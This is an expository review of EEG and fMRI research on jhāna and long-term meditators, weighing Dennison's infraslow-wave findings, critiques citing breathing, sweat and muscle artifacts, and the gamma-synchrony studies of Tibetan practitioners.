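| Height of wave | Power relative to 20 microvolts | Power relative to 30 microvolts |
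|---|---|---|
| 417 microvolts (mean) | 435 times | 193 times |
| 2,000 microvolts | 10,000 times | 4,444 times |
| 2,255 microvolts (highest of the 600) | 12,713 times | 5,650 times |

The average wave thus has about 200 to 400 times the power of the resting EEG. Only the most extreme waves reach 10,000 times the resting power, and only when compared with the lower resting value. The five meditators' own resting voltages ranged from about 20 to 70 microvolts. Compared with a resting voltage of 50 microvolts, the average wave has about 70 times the power.

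Even these lower figures compare power at different frequencies. The resting figure mostly reflects alpha waves at about 10 Hz, and slower activity has more power in everybody. Kropotov (2022), in *The enigma of infra-slow fluctuations in the human EEG*, gives the usual approximation for the EEG's irregular background, in which power is proportional to 1/fᵇ, where f is the frequency and b is typically between 0 and 3. If b is 2, this background has (10/0.125)² = 6,400 times as much power per hertz at 0.125 Hz as at 10 Hz, whatever the person is doing. A fair ratio would divide a meditator's infraslow power during meditation by the same person's at rest. Dennison recorded both periods but does not report this ratio.

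### Spindles, spike-waves and deliberate seizure-like episodes

Spindles are short bursts of waves that swell and then fade. They are typical of stage 2 sleep, a fairly light stage. The meditators' spindles had about the same amplitude as those of sleepers, but they lasted about seven times as long and occurred about ten times as often. They always involved the back of the head. Dennison also found that people with more than 30 years of practice were 38% more likely to have spindles below 10 Hz, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.092).

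The spike-waves were bursts of sharp, repeated peaks. Most lasted 3 to 12 seconds, and one lasted about 50. In absence epilepsy, such bursts usually interrupt consciousness, but the meditators noticed no change in their experience. Estimated sources at the back of the head accounted for 89% of the activity.

Dennison found that the spike-waves had harmonics, which are extra peaks in the spectrum at multiples of the basic frequency. One burst had peaks at about 5.4, 10.7 and 16.1 Hz. He knew of no reports of harmonics in epileptic spike-waves, and he treats the meditators' harmonics as a sign of a different mechanism. But mathematically, any regularly repeating wave other than a sine wave has harmonics, so a regular train of epileptic spikes would have them too.

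Some meditators in this tradition use breathing techniques to bring on intense pīti, with shaking or jerking of the body, and then calm it into deeper absorption. They say this causes no discomfort and that they can stop whenever they like. Dennison shows two examples. In one, spike-waves appeared at the back of the head, followed by three brief bursts across the whole scalp and then the main episode. The meditator jerked mildly up and down, and the voltage at one electrode on the right side of the head reached about 3,000 microvolts. In the other, which lasted 150 seconds, the jerks were stronger and the first bursts coincided with the ends of out-breaths.

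The evidence that the participants were awake is fairly good. They kept their posture and muscle tone, responded quickly to spoken cues and showed no grogginess afterwards, which doesn't look like deep sleep or coma. But Dennison describes no test of responsiveness timed to a particular wave or burst, so a lapse of a few seconds could have gone unnoticed, as such lapses often do in absence epilepsy.

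### Dennison's interpretation

Dennison calls everyday awareness the "default sensory consciousness". He includes memory, thought and even dreams because he thinks they all take a sensory form and revolve around what matters to the self. He argues that meditators in jhāna withdraw their personal involvement from this consciousness, and that their EEG shows this withdrawal.

On this account, spindles appear first, as meditators loosen the brain's habits of attention and approach the first jhāna. Infraslow waves follow as pīti builds and the meditator moves towards the second jhāna and beyond. Spike-waves reflect disruption of a loop between the visual cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Dennison links this loop to the sense of being an "I" who sees. At the deepest stage, the alpha rhythm has almost disappeared and activity is concentrated at the crown of the head.

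His 2022 book, *Jhāna Consciousness*, describes a "vertical axis" that runs from the crown through the brainstem into the body. It presents jhāna as a different mode of consciousness, not an altered state of the ordinary one.

The main weakness of this research is the link between the waves and the jhānas. In a pilot study, Dennison found no clear EEG signature for each jhāna when he relied on meditators' reports, so in the main study he inferred their progress partly from the EEG. He classified meditators with strong infraslow waves and few spindles as being in the second jhāna or higher. The same recordings are therefore not independent evidence that infraslow waves are characteristic of the higher jhānas.

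The vertical axis is even more speculative. EEG barely detects activity in the brainstem, so the lower part of the axis is based on known anatomical connections to the cortex near the crown.

The waves might also mean less for theories of consciousness than their size suggests, even if they come from the cortex. If neurons fell silent during an eight-second wave as they do during the slow waves of sleep, large parts of the cortex might be silent for seconds at a time, which is hard to reconcile with quick responses to speech. Dennison considers whether the waves put parts of the cortex to sleep, but rejects the idea because the meditators reported heightened awareness. Infraslow waves could instead make neurons gradually more and less excitable without silencing them. Kropotov cites evidence for this from ordinary people, whose muscle responses to magnetic stimulation of the brain varied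 in size with the phase of the infraslow wave. Such waves would differ from those of deep sleep and coma in their effect on neurons as well as their speed.

### The Bonn commentary and Dennison's reply

Five months after the study appeared, three epilepsy researchers at the University of Bonn, Fell, von Wrede and Cox (2019), published a critical response. They praised Dennison's decision to show the waveforms themselves and the experience of his participants, but thought he had probably misclassified most of what he found. In *Response*, Dennison (2020) called their approach "patronizing, simplistic and dismissive" and answered several of their points.

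#### Spindles and the alpha rhythm

Fell and colleagues argue that the spindles are ordinary alpha waves. They have alpha's frequency, are strongest at the back of the head, and swell and fade as alpha does when a person rests with closed eyes. Fast sleep spindles, by contrast, are strongest towards the top of the head, and slow ones at the front.

Dennison replies that he never equated the two. In his view, meditation breaks up the alpha rhythm into spindles, which have a recognizable symmetrical shape. He adds that the main peaks in his data, at 8.63 and 9.20 Hz, are lower than the typical alpha peak of 10 Hz.

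Both peaks fall within the 8–12 Hz range that Fell and colleagues use for alpha. Age could also explain the lower frequencies in the most experienced group, because alpha tends to slow with age and people with over 30 years of practice are usually older. Dennison could have tested his idea by counting spindles in the same people at rest. Without that count, alpha is the simpler explanation.

#### Infraslow waves and sweat

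Sweat changes the electrical properties of the skin under an electrode. According to Fell and colleagues, this can produce large, slow voltage changes at many electrodes that look very like Dennison's infraslow waves. Because sweat does not affect every electrode at the same moment, the voltages may also appear to travel.

Dennison was "astonished" by this suggestion. His participants wore light clothes in well-ventilated rooms and sat still, and he checked the electrode contacts before, during and after the recordings. The waves looked similar across different people, different equipment and recordings made one to three years apart. In two people, they began soon after the instruction to start meditating, when sudden sweating seems unlikely.

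This is a reasonable answer to the idea that the meditators were too hot. Heavy sweating would also not easily explain waves that keep a steady rhythm for 20 minutes. But arousal, a sudden instruction or a deep breath can also change skin voltages by activating the sweat glands within seconds, even in a cool room. A quick onset fits such a response well. One of the two meditators whose waves began quickly also had the isolated waves at the forehead, and Dennison had set that person aside because he suspected a different mechanism.

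Good electrode contact doesn't rule out skin voltages. Kropotov writes that the best way to avoid them is to puncture the skin under each electrode, which short-circuits the skin's voltage. Dennison used a mildly abrasive gel, which helps but is a weaker precaution.

Fell and colleagues also suggest that the waves may be ordinary infraslow oscillations, which occur in waking and sleep. The frequency fits, since eight of ten resting people in one study that Kropotov reviews had oscillations between 0.07 and 0.14 Hz. The size fits less well, because Kropotov's account implies that such oscillations usually reach tens of microvolts, not hundreds. Dennison replies that researchers still understand these oscillations poorly and that jhāna offers the first case in which people cause them deliberately. He would need to compare jhāna with rest to show that the meditators cause them.

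They also say that the frequency of these waves depends on the filter settings. The reply does not address this, but the original paper partly answers it. Dennison measured the time between peaks directly, and his filter kept frequencies down to 0.032 Hz, about a quarter of the frequency he reports.

#### Spike-waves, seizures and muscle activity

In epilepsy, each spike comes with a slow wave lasting about 200 to 500 milliseconds. Fell and colleagues see bursts of several spikes in Dennison's examples but no pronounced slow waves. They accept that the activity is unusual, provided that Dennison excluded artifacts carefully, but they don't accept that it resembles epilepsy. Dennison replies that its differences from epilepsy were central to his argument. The two sides now mostly disagree about what to call the activity, and neither has shown what produces the bursts.

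The disagreement about the deliberate episodes is more serious. Fell and colleagues attribute these recordings to muscle activity or technical artifacts. Dennison accepts that muscle activity is a problem in the more violent episode but insists that the milder one clearly shows activity in the cortex, both at the electrodes and in the source analysis. The source analysis can't establish this, because it assumes that all voltages come from the brain. The meditator was also jerking rhythmically, which could have moved the electrodes in the same rhythm. These two episodes are therefore weak evidence that anyone can produce seizure activity in the brain at will.

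#### Breathing and the missing comparison with rest

Fell and colleagues note that altered breathing can markedly change the EEG, and that breath control is part of this practice. They consider it a more fundamental problem that Dennison recorded his participants at rest but never showed that the spindles, infraslow waves or spike-waves were stronger in meditation. The features might occur whenever these people sit quietly with their eyes closed.

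Dennison's reply does not address either point. His original table lists each person's resting voltage, and most values are unremarkable, which makes it less likely that waves of 1,000 microvolts were already present at rest. The table does not show whether smaller infraslow waves, spindles or spike-waves were present then. Rest also always came first, so any comparison would need a second rest period at the end to rule out changes in the gel, the skin or the meditator's posture over the session.

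### The match between waves and breaths

Dennison's own data strengthen the breathing objection. In one recording, the average infraslow wave lasted 9.59 seconds and the average breath 9.88 seconds. Dennison says that he saw a close relationship between the two whenever he measured breathing, but that his software did not allow a detailed analysis.

The averages of 9.59 and 9.88 seconds differ by only 3%. If both were exact, the two rhythms would drift apart by one full cycle about every five and a half minutes. But the individual waves varied too much for such a small difference to be meaningful, so the figures are compatible with one wave per breath. They don't prove it, because two rhythms can have the same average length without being locked together.

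Dennison proposes that breathing sets the pace of jhāna consciousness, much as the alpha rhythm sets the pace of everyday consciousness. One breath lasts almost a hundred times as long as one alpha wave, which he thinks might explain why meditators feel that time expands. However, breathing could also influence the EEG without setting the pace of consciousness.

One possible explanation for the large voltages is overbreathing, which lowers carbon dioxide in the blood. Kropotov reports that this can shift the voltage on the scalp by up to 2 millivolts (2,000 microvolts) for several minutes. The shift probably does not come from neurons. Researchers think it arises across the blood–brain barrier, which separates the blood from brain tissue. Dennison's claim that voltages above 2,000 microvolts are unprecedented is therefore too strong, although overbreathing causes a slow drift rather than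 a train of waves.

Windmann, Dreier and colleagues measured this effect in 15 people about to have surgery (*Increased Direct Current-Electroencephalography Shifts During Induction of Anesthesia in Elderly Patients*, 2022). Two minutes of overbreathing shifted the voltage at the crown by a median of 487 microvolts. The team chose the crown because earlier work had found the largest shifts there, and it is also where Dennison's infraslow waves were strongest.

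Carbon dioxide is unlikely to explain the waves fully, because its level changes too slowly. The patients' voltage changed by about 39.5 microvolts for each millimetre of mercury (mmHg) that carbon dioxide fell. At that rate, a wave of 417 microvolts would require carbon dioxide to swing by more than 10 mmHg within every breath, but the patients took two minutes of deliberate effort to lower it by 11 mmHg. Carbon dioxide could more easily explain an even slower drift of about 0.02 Hz that Dennison saw beneath the waves in two people.

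A change in breathing might also explain some of the loss of alpha, which Dennison interprets as a withdrawal from everyday consciousness. *Arterial CO2 Fluctuations Modulate Neuronal Rhythmicity* reports that alpha, beta and low gamma activity weakened when carbon dioxide rose by as little as 2 to 3 mmHg. Slow breathing can raise carbon dioxide unless each breath is also deeper. In *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality*, Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners breathed more slowly in jhāna than in mindfulness meditation.

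Carbon dioxide also matters for the seizure-like episodes. Doctors have long used overbreathing to provoke absence seizures for diagnosis. In *Respiratory alkalosis provokes spike-wave discharges in seizure-prone rats*, overbreathing triggered spike-wave seizures only in animals already prone to them, and extra carbon dioxide suppressed the seizures. Dennison doubts that carbon dioxide played a role in the second episode he describes, because the meditator's breathing stayed regular until the disturbance was well under way. But regular breaths can still be too deep, and he doesn't report measuring carbon dioxide.

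Skin responses are a better candidate for the source of the infraslow waves, since they can follow individual breaths. Sihn and Kim (2022), in *Brain Infraslow Activity Correlates With Arousal Levels*, studied recordings from 12 expert and 12 novice meditators. On average, the infraslow EEG was related to skin conductance, a measure of sweat gland activity, at 98% of each person's electrodes. The two signals changed almost simultaneously. The EEG was also related to breathing, but less strongly and with a long delay.

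Sihn and Kim conclude that infraslow brain activity reflects arousal. They may be right, but a skin voltage that leaked into the EEG would produce the same correlation, and they only filtered the signal to remove artifacts. Their analysis also stopped at 0.1 Hz, slightly below the frequency of Dennison's waves, so it doesn't show that his waves came from the skin. Still, it shows that every infraslow recording of meditation needs to be tested for skin voltages.

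Finally, every breath moves the body a little. Dennison bundled the electrode wires or used a wireless amplifier on the cap, which should have prevented most of the pulling on the electrodes. Small head movements could still have changed the pressure on them, especially in people sitting on the floor without support.

A breathing artifact would explain the steady rhythm, which sweating from heat does not. It would also fit Dennison's remark that an earlier EEG study of one jhāna practitioner, who followed a method without breath control, gave very different results. But a real brain rhythm that follows the breath would fit both observations equally well.

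### Attempts at replication

The closest thing to an independent replication is a conference poster. Newman, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain waves during deep meditative absorption*, recorded 11 experts in Theravada jhāna, one advanced yoga practitioner and 10 less experienced meditators. Unlike Dennison, they compared meditation with a baseline. Alpha fell in all groups, and fell further in people with more expertise. The experts also had more infraslow, delta and gamma activity during meditation.

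This agrees with Dennison's finding that little alpha remained in the people with the strongest infraslow waves. But it poses a problem for his account of spindles, because if alpha falls during meditation, the spindles may just be what is left of the resting rhythm.

The poster provides limited support for the infraslow waves. Its abstract gives no amplitudes, so the increase may have been far smaller than Dennison's. It doesn't mention breathing or skin responses, and the increases occurred at the two ends of the frequency range, where artifacts are most likely. Most of the team worked for All Here, a company in Geneva.

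Other evidence is weaker or conflicts with these findings. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Jhana meditation* claims that a team led by Devaney replicated the early brain findings in different people, but it cites only a manuscript in preparation. It also credits Dennison with finding a distinct brain pattern for each jhāna, though he says he did not. In *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation*, Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues found lower EEG power during jhāna in one very experienced meditator.

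An independent check may soon be easier. In July 2026, Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues announced an open dataset in *Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states*, with Devaney among the contributors. Anyone could search it for waves like Dennison's, provided the equipment recorded frequencies as low as 0.1 Hz.

### A recording that could settle the dispute

A study could test whether breathing alone causes the large waves by recording meditators at rest, in jhāna and at rest again. The meditators would also reproduce the speed and depth of their jhāna breathing without meditating, and a group of non-meditators would copy the same pattern. If the waves appeared in everyone who breathed this way, jhāna would not be necessary to produce them. If they appeared only in jhāna, breathing alone could not be the cause.

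The researchers would also need to measure skin conductance, head movement, muscle activity and carbon dioxide throughout. *Simultaneous measurement of DC-EEG and transcutaneous pCO2* (2022) describes equipment that records very slow EEG voltages while measuring carbon dioxide through a sensor on the skin. The researchers could also puncture the skin under some electrodes and leave it intact under neighbouring ones. Puncturing should shrink or remove a voltage that comes from the skin, but have little effect on one that comes from the brain.

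MEG would provide a second check, because skin voltages affect it much less than EEG. However, small head movements and magnetic noise can look like slow waves in MEG at very low frequencies. Raters blind to the condition should count the features in both the EEG and MEG recordings.

The same session could test what the waves mean for consciousness. The researchers could play quiet sounds at different points in the wave and ask meditators to press a button whenever they heard one. If the cortex falls silent during part of each wave, responses to sounds played then should be slow, weak or absent. If the task pulled some meditators out of jhāna, the team could drop the button and measure only the brain's automatic response to the sounds. This would show whether the cortex was still reacting, but not whether the meditator heard anything.

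## High-amplitude gamma activity in long-term Tibetan practitioners

Dennison's infraslow waves don't fit easily with theories that link slow brain activity to unconsciousness. In the 1990s, many neuroscientists suspected that consciousness depends on neurons in separate parts of the brain firing in synchrony at gamma frequencies, which are at the fast end of the EEG's range. In 2004, a University of Wisconsin team reported that Tibetan Buddhist practitioners could produce unusually strong and synchronized gamma activity by meditating, which at first seemed to support this theory.

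The theory grew out of the "binding problem". The visual cortex processes an object's colour, shape and movement in different places, yet people see a single object. In the late 1980s, Charles Gray and Wolf Singer found that separate neurons responding to the same object can fire in synchrony about 40 times a second, which might mark their signals as belonging together. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that this synchrony makes the signals conscious.

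### The 2004 experiment

In *Long-term meditators self-induce high-amplitude gamma synchrony during mental practice* (2004), Lutz, Greischar and colleagues compared eight practitioners with ten students. The practitioners had trained in the Nyingma and Kagyu traditions for 15 to 40 years. The team estimated from their daily practice and retreats that each had meditated for 10,000 to 50,000 hours, counting each day of retreat as eight hours. The students had never meditated before; they received instructions a week before the recording and were supposed to practise for an hour a day.

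Both groups practised a form of compassion meditation in which the meditator tries to let compassion fill the mind without directing it at any particular person or image. The students prepared by thinking of someone they loved and then extending the feeling to all beings. The practitioners said they took 5 to 15 seconds to reach the meditative state.

After an initial rest period, each person alternated four times between 30 seconds of rest and 60 seconds of meditation, for a total of four minutes of meditation. The team defined gamma as 25 to 42 Hz.

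The researchers first divided gamma power by the power of slower rhythms, from 4 to 13 Hz. During meditation, this ratio rose by more than twice its normal variation at rest in all eight practitioners, but in only two of the ten students. Since the ratio can also rise when slow rhythms weaken, they then analysed gamma on its own. After they corrected for muscle activity, the average increase in gamma power was about 30 times as large in the practitioners as in the students.

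That figure compares the groups' increases in gamma, not their gamma levels. Suppose both groups start at 10 units. If the students rise to 10.1 and the practitioners to 13, the practitioners' increase is 30 times as large, but their gamma is only about 29% stronger than the students'.

To measure synchrony, the team tracked the phase of the gamma wave (its position in the cycle) at each electrode. They counted two electrodes as synchronized if the difference between their phases stayed steadier than it would between two independent noise signals. The number of synchronized pairs, out of 294, grew more in the practitioners than in the students. In the one practitioner whose recording the paper describes in detail, synchrony between the two halves of the brain rose by about 30%.

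Even before meditating, the practitioners had a higher ratio of gamma to slow activity at rest than the comparison group, and their ratio stayed higher during the rest periods between meditations. Among the practitioners, the initial ratio correlated with hours of practice (r = 0.79) but only weakly with age (r = 0.23).

The correlation between practice and gamma is weaker evidence than it looks. With eight people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. It was also the only significant one of the six such correlations tested, and at p = 0.02 it would not remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

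The groups are also hard to compare. The practitioners averaged 49 years old and the students 21. A difference remained when the team compared only the three youngest practitioners, aged 25, 34 and 36, with the students. But the groups also differed in culture and first language, and probably in diet and sleep. People with unusual gamma activity might also be more likely to become monks or to persist with long retreats. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that only studies that follow the same people over time can show whether training causes the difference.

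### How muscles produce gamma

When a muscle contracts, its fibres produce electrical impulses at slightly different times, which add up to an irregular voltage. This voltage contains frequencies from about 20 to 300 Hz (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013, *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*), a range that includes the whole gamma band. Muscle activity at the temples can reach about 100 microvolts, while gamma from the brain can be under 1 microvolt, a power ratio of at least 10,000 to 1.

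| Muscles | Frequency at which their activity is strongest |
|---|---|
| Forehead | 20–40 Hz |
| Temples | 40–80 Hz |
| Jaw | 50–60 Hz |
| Around the eyes | About 65 Hz |
| Back of the head and neck | About 100 Hz |

Researchers can easily see and remove large bursts of muscle activity, but weak, continuous tension is harder to detect. To measure it, some laboratories have temporarily paralysed healthy volunteers who stayed awake. In the experiments Muthukumaraswamy reviews, ordinary resting EEG had about five times as much power at 40 Hz as EEG recorded under paralysis, and about ten times as much at 80 Hz. Muscles therefore supplied roughly 80% of the power at 40 Hz in recordings that looked clean. The contamination was strongest at the edges of the electrode cap but also reached the middle of the head.

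Comparing meditation with rest doesn't rule out muscle activity as the source of scalp gamma, because mental effort can change muscle tension. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) reports that high-frequency scalp activity increased in 98 people when they performed mental tasks. (EMG is the electrical activity of muscles.) Four paralysed volunteers showed no significant change in gamma during such tasks. Four people are too few to rule out a small change in brain gamma, but the result makes muscle a serious explanation for any rise in scalp gamma. Someone generating intense compassion could easily change expression slightly without noticing.

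### The attempts to exclude muscle activity

Lutz and colleagues tried to deal with muscle contamination in several ways. They first discarded stretches of EEG with visible muscle activity. Power above 80 Hz still rose during meditation, and since the skull filters out most brain activity at such high frequencies, they assumed this power came from muscles. They then adjusted the gamma results statistically for changes in power between 80 and 120 Hz. The practitioners' increase was still larger than the students', but the difference was only just significant at the usual 0.05 level.

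The adjustment works well only if muscle activity rises and falls together in both bands. A forehead muscle whose activity peaks at 30 or 40 Hz could add a lot of power between 25 and 42 Hz and much less above 80 Hz.

The team also noted that gamma stayed high during the rest periods after meditation, when they saw little sign of muscle activity. The paralysis experiments weaken this argument, since resting EEG can look clean and still contain a lot of muscle activity. In another check, deliberately exaggerated muscle tension produced a different spectrum from meditation. This is evidence against strong tensing of the same muscles as the source of the gamma, but slight involuntary tension may involve other muscles.

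A test with sounds provides better evidence. In the two practitioners with the strongest gamma, its amplitude just before a sound predicted the size of the fast response that followed. Muscle activity unrelated to the sound should not predict this response, so some of the gamma probably came from the brain. But the test covered only two people, and it does not show how much of the increase during meditation came from the brain.

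For the synchrony analysis, the team measured each electrode against the average of its six neighbours. This removes much of the activity that spreads across the scalp from a distant muscle and could make two sites look synchronized. In *Surface Laplacian of central scalp electrical signals is insensitive to muscle contamination*, Fitzgibbon, Lewis and colleagues tested a closely related method on paralysed volunteers and found that it worked well near the middle of the head. The method is less reliable close to the muscles, and most of the electrodes in the 2004 analysis were at the sides of the head, from the forehead to behind the ears.

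### Later studies of meditators

The best later evidence comes from recordings at the back of the head, further from the facial muscles. *Occipital gamma activation during Vipassana meditation* reports more gamma activity there during insight meditation, especially in people who had practised daily for at least ten years.

*Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions* (Braboszcz, Cahn and colleagues, 2017) compared three groups of meditators with a control group of similar age who did not meditate, with 16 people in each group. One group of meditators repeated a mantra, one scanned the body for sensations, and one practised open awareness without an object. All three had more gamma activity between 60 and 110 Hz at the back of the head than the control group. Gamma activity also correlated weakly with hours of practice (r = 0.33).

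However, the meditators' gamma did not differ significantly between meditation and deliberate recall of past events. It fell in two of the three groups when they moved from watching the breath to their usual practice. The study therefore supports a lasting difference between meditators and other people, but not the surge during meditation that Lutz and colleagues reported.

Braboszcz and colleagues separated the EEG into components and removed those that looked like activity from the eyes or temples. The temple muscles were no more active in meditators than in controls. But this check doesn't cover the neck muscles, which are close to the back of the head and most active at around 100 Hz. The meditators might have held their heads differently, which could have changed their neck muscle activity.

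Recording EEG during sleep reduces interference from muscle activity, because muscles relax. Ferrarelli, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced Mindfulness Meditators Exhibit Higher Parietal-Occipital EEG Gamma Activity during NREM Sleep*, studied Buddhist meditators with about 8,700 hours of practice on average. During non-REM sleep, the meditators had more gamma towards the back of the head than people who did not meditate. This is probably the strongest evidence that part of the lasting difference comes from the brain.

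*Simultaneous enhancement of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators* (Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also supports a difference between meditators and controls, but changes what it might mean. The study paired 30 practitioners of Rajyoga, an Indian open-eye practice, with 30 people of the same sex and nearly the same age. The meditators had more power between 30 and 80 Hz, both at rest and in meditation. Power at the front and sides of the head, where muscle contamination is worst, also rose in the controls during a relaxation exercise, while power at the back rose mainly in the meditators.

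This extra power was spread across a wide range of frequencies, with no distinct peak. A 40 Hz rhythm should produce a peak around 40 Hz, so Biswas and colleagues accept that the activity is not a gamma rhythm in the strict sense. They also found no correlation between the activity and hours of practice, though they had not designed the study to look for one.

The same participants watched striped patterns that are known to produce a true gamma rhythm in the visual cortex. The slower part of this rhythm, at 24 to 34 Hz, increased more in meditators, and the difference was clear in the second of two sessions. Facial tension is an unlikely cause, because the increase occurred in response to the patterns and was strongest at the back of the head. But the size of this increase was unrelated to the rise in gamma during meditation, so it doesn't show where that rise came from.

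In *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, Pascarella, Thölke and colleagues (2025) used MEG to record 12 Theravada monks, two of whom they later excluded, during concentration and insight meditation. The non-rhythmic background of the power spectrum became flatter in meditation, which raises high frequencies relative to low ones even if no rhythm gets stronger. After the team subtracted this background, gamma power was lower in meditation than at rest. Some earlier reports of increased gamma may therefore reflect a flatter spectrum, to which muscle activity can also contribute.

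Results from 2026 remain mixed. *EEG-Based Characterization of Samatha and Vipassana Meditation States* (2026) found more gamma activity in both kinds of meditation, mainly at the front and front sides of the head. The paper attributes the stronger increase in insight (Vipassana) meditation to higher-order thinking, although signals from tense facial muscles would appear in the same places. In *Comparative EEG analysis of Sutra and Tantra meditations*, Boytsova, Norbu and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in EEG power between rest and meditation in 41 Tibetan monks. They suggest that very experienced monks each develop their own way of meditating, which would hide any common pattern and make the result only weak evidence against a gamma effect.

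None of these studies repeated the 2004 experiment with the same objectless compassion practice, so they cannot directly confirm or refute its main result. Long-term meditators probably have somewhat more fast activity at the back of the head, but the evidence that compassion meditation produces exceptionally strong gamma in the brain still comes mainly from eight people. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review from August 2026, still repeats the original correlation of 0.79.

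### Gamma without consciousness

Lutz and colleagues suggested that the synchrony might reflect a change in the quality of moment-to-moment awareness. This would fit Crick and Koch's proposal if gamma synchrony were a reliable sign of consciousness. Scalp gamma usually falls when people lose consciousness under propofol, but their muscles also relax, which could explain some of the fall.

Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, separated the effects of paralysis and sedation. They analysed recordings of six volunteers who were awake, awake but completely paralysed, and then paralysed and deeply sedated with propofol. They trained a computer program to tell ordinary waking from sedation using gamma power, and it did so almost perfectly. But it classified only 1% of the recordings from the awake, paralysed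 volunteers as aware, because it had relied largely on muscle activity.

Lempel-Ziv complexity did no better, at 0%, while alpha power identified 93% correctly. These percentages are imprecise because they come from six people, and the confidence interval for gamma reached 39%. Gamma still differed between awake and sedated paralysed people, so the brain's own gamma may carry some information about consciousness, but a fall in scalp gamma under anaesthesia is poor evidence that it does.

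There is also direct evidence that gamma synchrony can occur without consciousness. Gray and Singer's influential recordings came largely from anaesthetised cats. The neurons synchronised when the cats' eyes were exposed to moving bars, although the cats presumably saw nothing. The extra gamma that Ferrarelli and colleagues found in sleeping meditators also suggests this, unless the meditators were having more experiences in non-REM sleep than other people.

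Lutz and colleagues wrote that some of their practitioners had the strongest gamma reported outside disease. Epileptic brain tissue can produce abnormal oscillations between 40 and 200 Hz, often near where seizures start. Muthukumaraswamy notes that researchers can record them in non-REM sleep, when muscles interfere less. These oscillations are often confined to a small area, so they may have little effect on consciousness either way. In a convulsive seizure, however, neurons across much of the brain fire in excessive synchrony while the person is unconscious. Such uniform activity limits how differently brain areas can respond, as do the large slow waves of deep sleep.

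*Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* describes an earlier study in which long-range gamma synchrony increased around six reported cessations. If correct, this finding would be a further counterexample, but the paper warns that muscle activity may explain the increase and avoids drawing conclusions from gamma in its own analysis.

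Crick and Koch later gave up the idea that synchrony at 40 Hz is sufficient for consciousness. Gamma may still accompany attention and other processing that often goes with being conscious, but Braboszcz and colleagues call its role in perception and cognition controversial. Biswas and colleagues point out that electrodes inside the brain pick up more power across the gamma range when nearby neurons fire more. The broad gamma increase found in many meditators could therefore mean that part of the cortex is more active, without any unusual synchrony between distant areas.

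## Whole-brain imaging of jhāna and its measured energy

fMRI avoids the muscle activity that complicates scalp recordings and can reach structures deep in the brain, but breathing and head movement can distort it. Since 2023, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School has published a series of fMRI studies of jhāna. The group uses a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnetic field gives a clearer signal from small structures such as those in the brainstem. Most of the papers describe a single practitioner. When the group scanned 20 meditators, some of the earlier results held up, but the one about "energy" did not.

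### One meditator in 27 runs

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) scanned a 51-year-old meditation teacher on five consecutive days for *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity*. He had practised jhāna for more than 25 years. They estimated his total practice at 23,110 hours, based on an hour a day plus about a year of retreat at 14 hours a day, but those figures add up to only about 14,000 hours.

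In each run, he lay with his eyes closed, went through the jhānas in order and pressed a button whenever he entered a new one. He stopped after the sixth because pressing would have disturbed the later transitions, so the team treated the last three jhānas as one stage. He entered the early jhānas through the breath, bodily feelings and the width of his attention, which is a lighter style than starting from an inner light.

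| Stage | Average time per run | Brain images in that time |
|---|---|---|
| First jhāna | 79 seconds | 27 |
| Second jhāna | 92 seconds | 32 |
| Third jhāna | 100 seconds | 34 |
| Fourth jhāna | 67 seconds | 23 |
| Fifth jhāna | 51 seconds | 17 |
| Sixth to eighth jhānas | 124 seconds | 43 |

These stretches are short for fMRI. In its later study, the group asked people to stay in each jhāna for at least three minutes to get reliable measurements. Repetition partly makes up for the short duration, since 27 visits to the fifth jhāna add up to nearly 23 minutes.

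After each run, he rated, from 1 to 10, how stable and wide his attention was, how intense each jhāna was, the quality particular to some of the jhānas, and how much inner narration remained.

For comparison, the meditator did two 8-minute tasks, each twice. In one, he silently narrated the events of the past two weeks, and in the other, he counted down from 10,000 in fives. The team used these tasks instead of rest because experienced meditators may start meditating when they rest. The meditator still reported meditative states during the first run of each task, so the team repeated its comparisons with only the second runs.

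### Changes at the front and back of the brain

Yang and colleagues measured regional homogeneity, which is how closely the signal in one tiny cube of brain tissue follows the signals in the 26 cubes around it. They ranked each cube's values over time and scored the agreement between the rankings from 0 to 1. They then averaged these scores within 538 regions and took higher scores as a sign of more activity.

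That step is an assumption. The calculation uses only ranks, so the score would stay the same if every fluctuation doubled in size. Anything that changes neighbouring cubes together, including a small head movement, can raise the score.

From the first jhāna to the last, scores rose in visual and parietal areas and in the somatomotor cortex, which handles touch and movement. They fell in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and deliberate control, and in part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Many regions changed nonlinearly, and some peaked at the fourth or fifth jhāna. When the meditator rated his attention as steadier or wider, or the jhāna as more intense, scores tended to be higher at the back of the brain and lower at the front. The team interprets this as a shift from narrative thought and deliberate control towards sensory processing.

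The evidence about pleasure is less convincing. Scores also rose across the series in the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the nucleus accumbens, two areas that respond to reward, and the team suggests that this reflects pleasure. But joy occurs in the early jhānas and neutral equanimity has replaced it by the fourth, so a rise that continues to the eighth doesn't match the reported experience.

His ratings of joy in the second jhāna were instead associated with higher scores in the right somatomotor cortex. The rating scale defined this joy as tingling, electric sensations and waves moving through the body, close to the traditional description of pīti. A link with cortex that handles bodily sensation is therefore plausible.

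The visual result seems to conflict with an earlier fMRI study, *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, by Hagerty and colleagues (2013), which compared another meditator's jhānas with rest and found less activity in visual, auditory and language areas. The two meditators trained in different traditions, and the teams used different comparison conditions and measures. Hagerty and colleagues looked at the level of the signal, which can fall in the visual cortex even while neighbouring parts of it fluctuate more closely together, so both results could be correct. Yang and colleagues also consider whether an inner light activated the visual cortex, but note that their participant did not use one to enter the jhānas.

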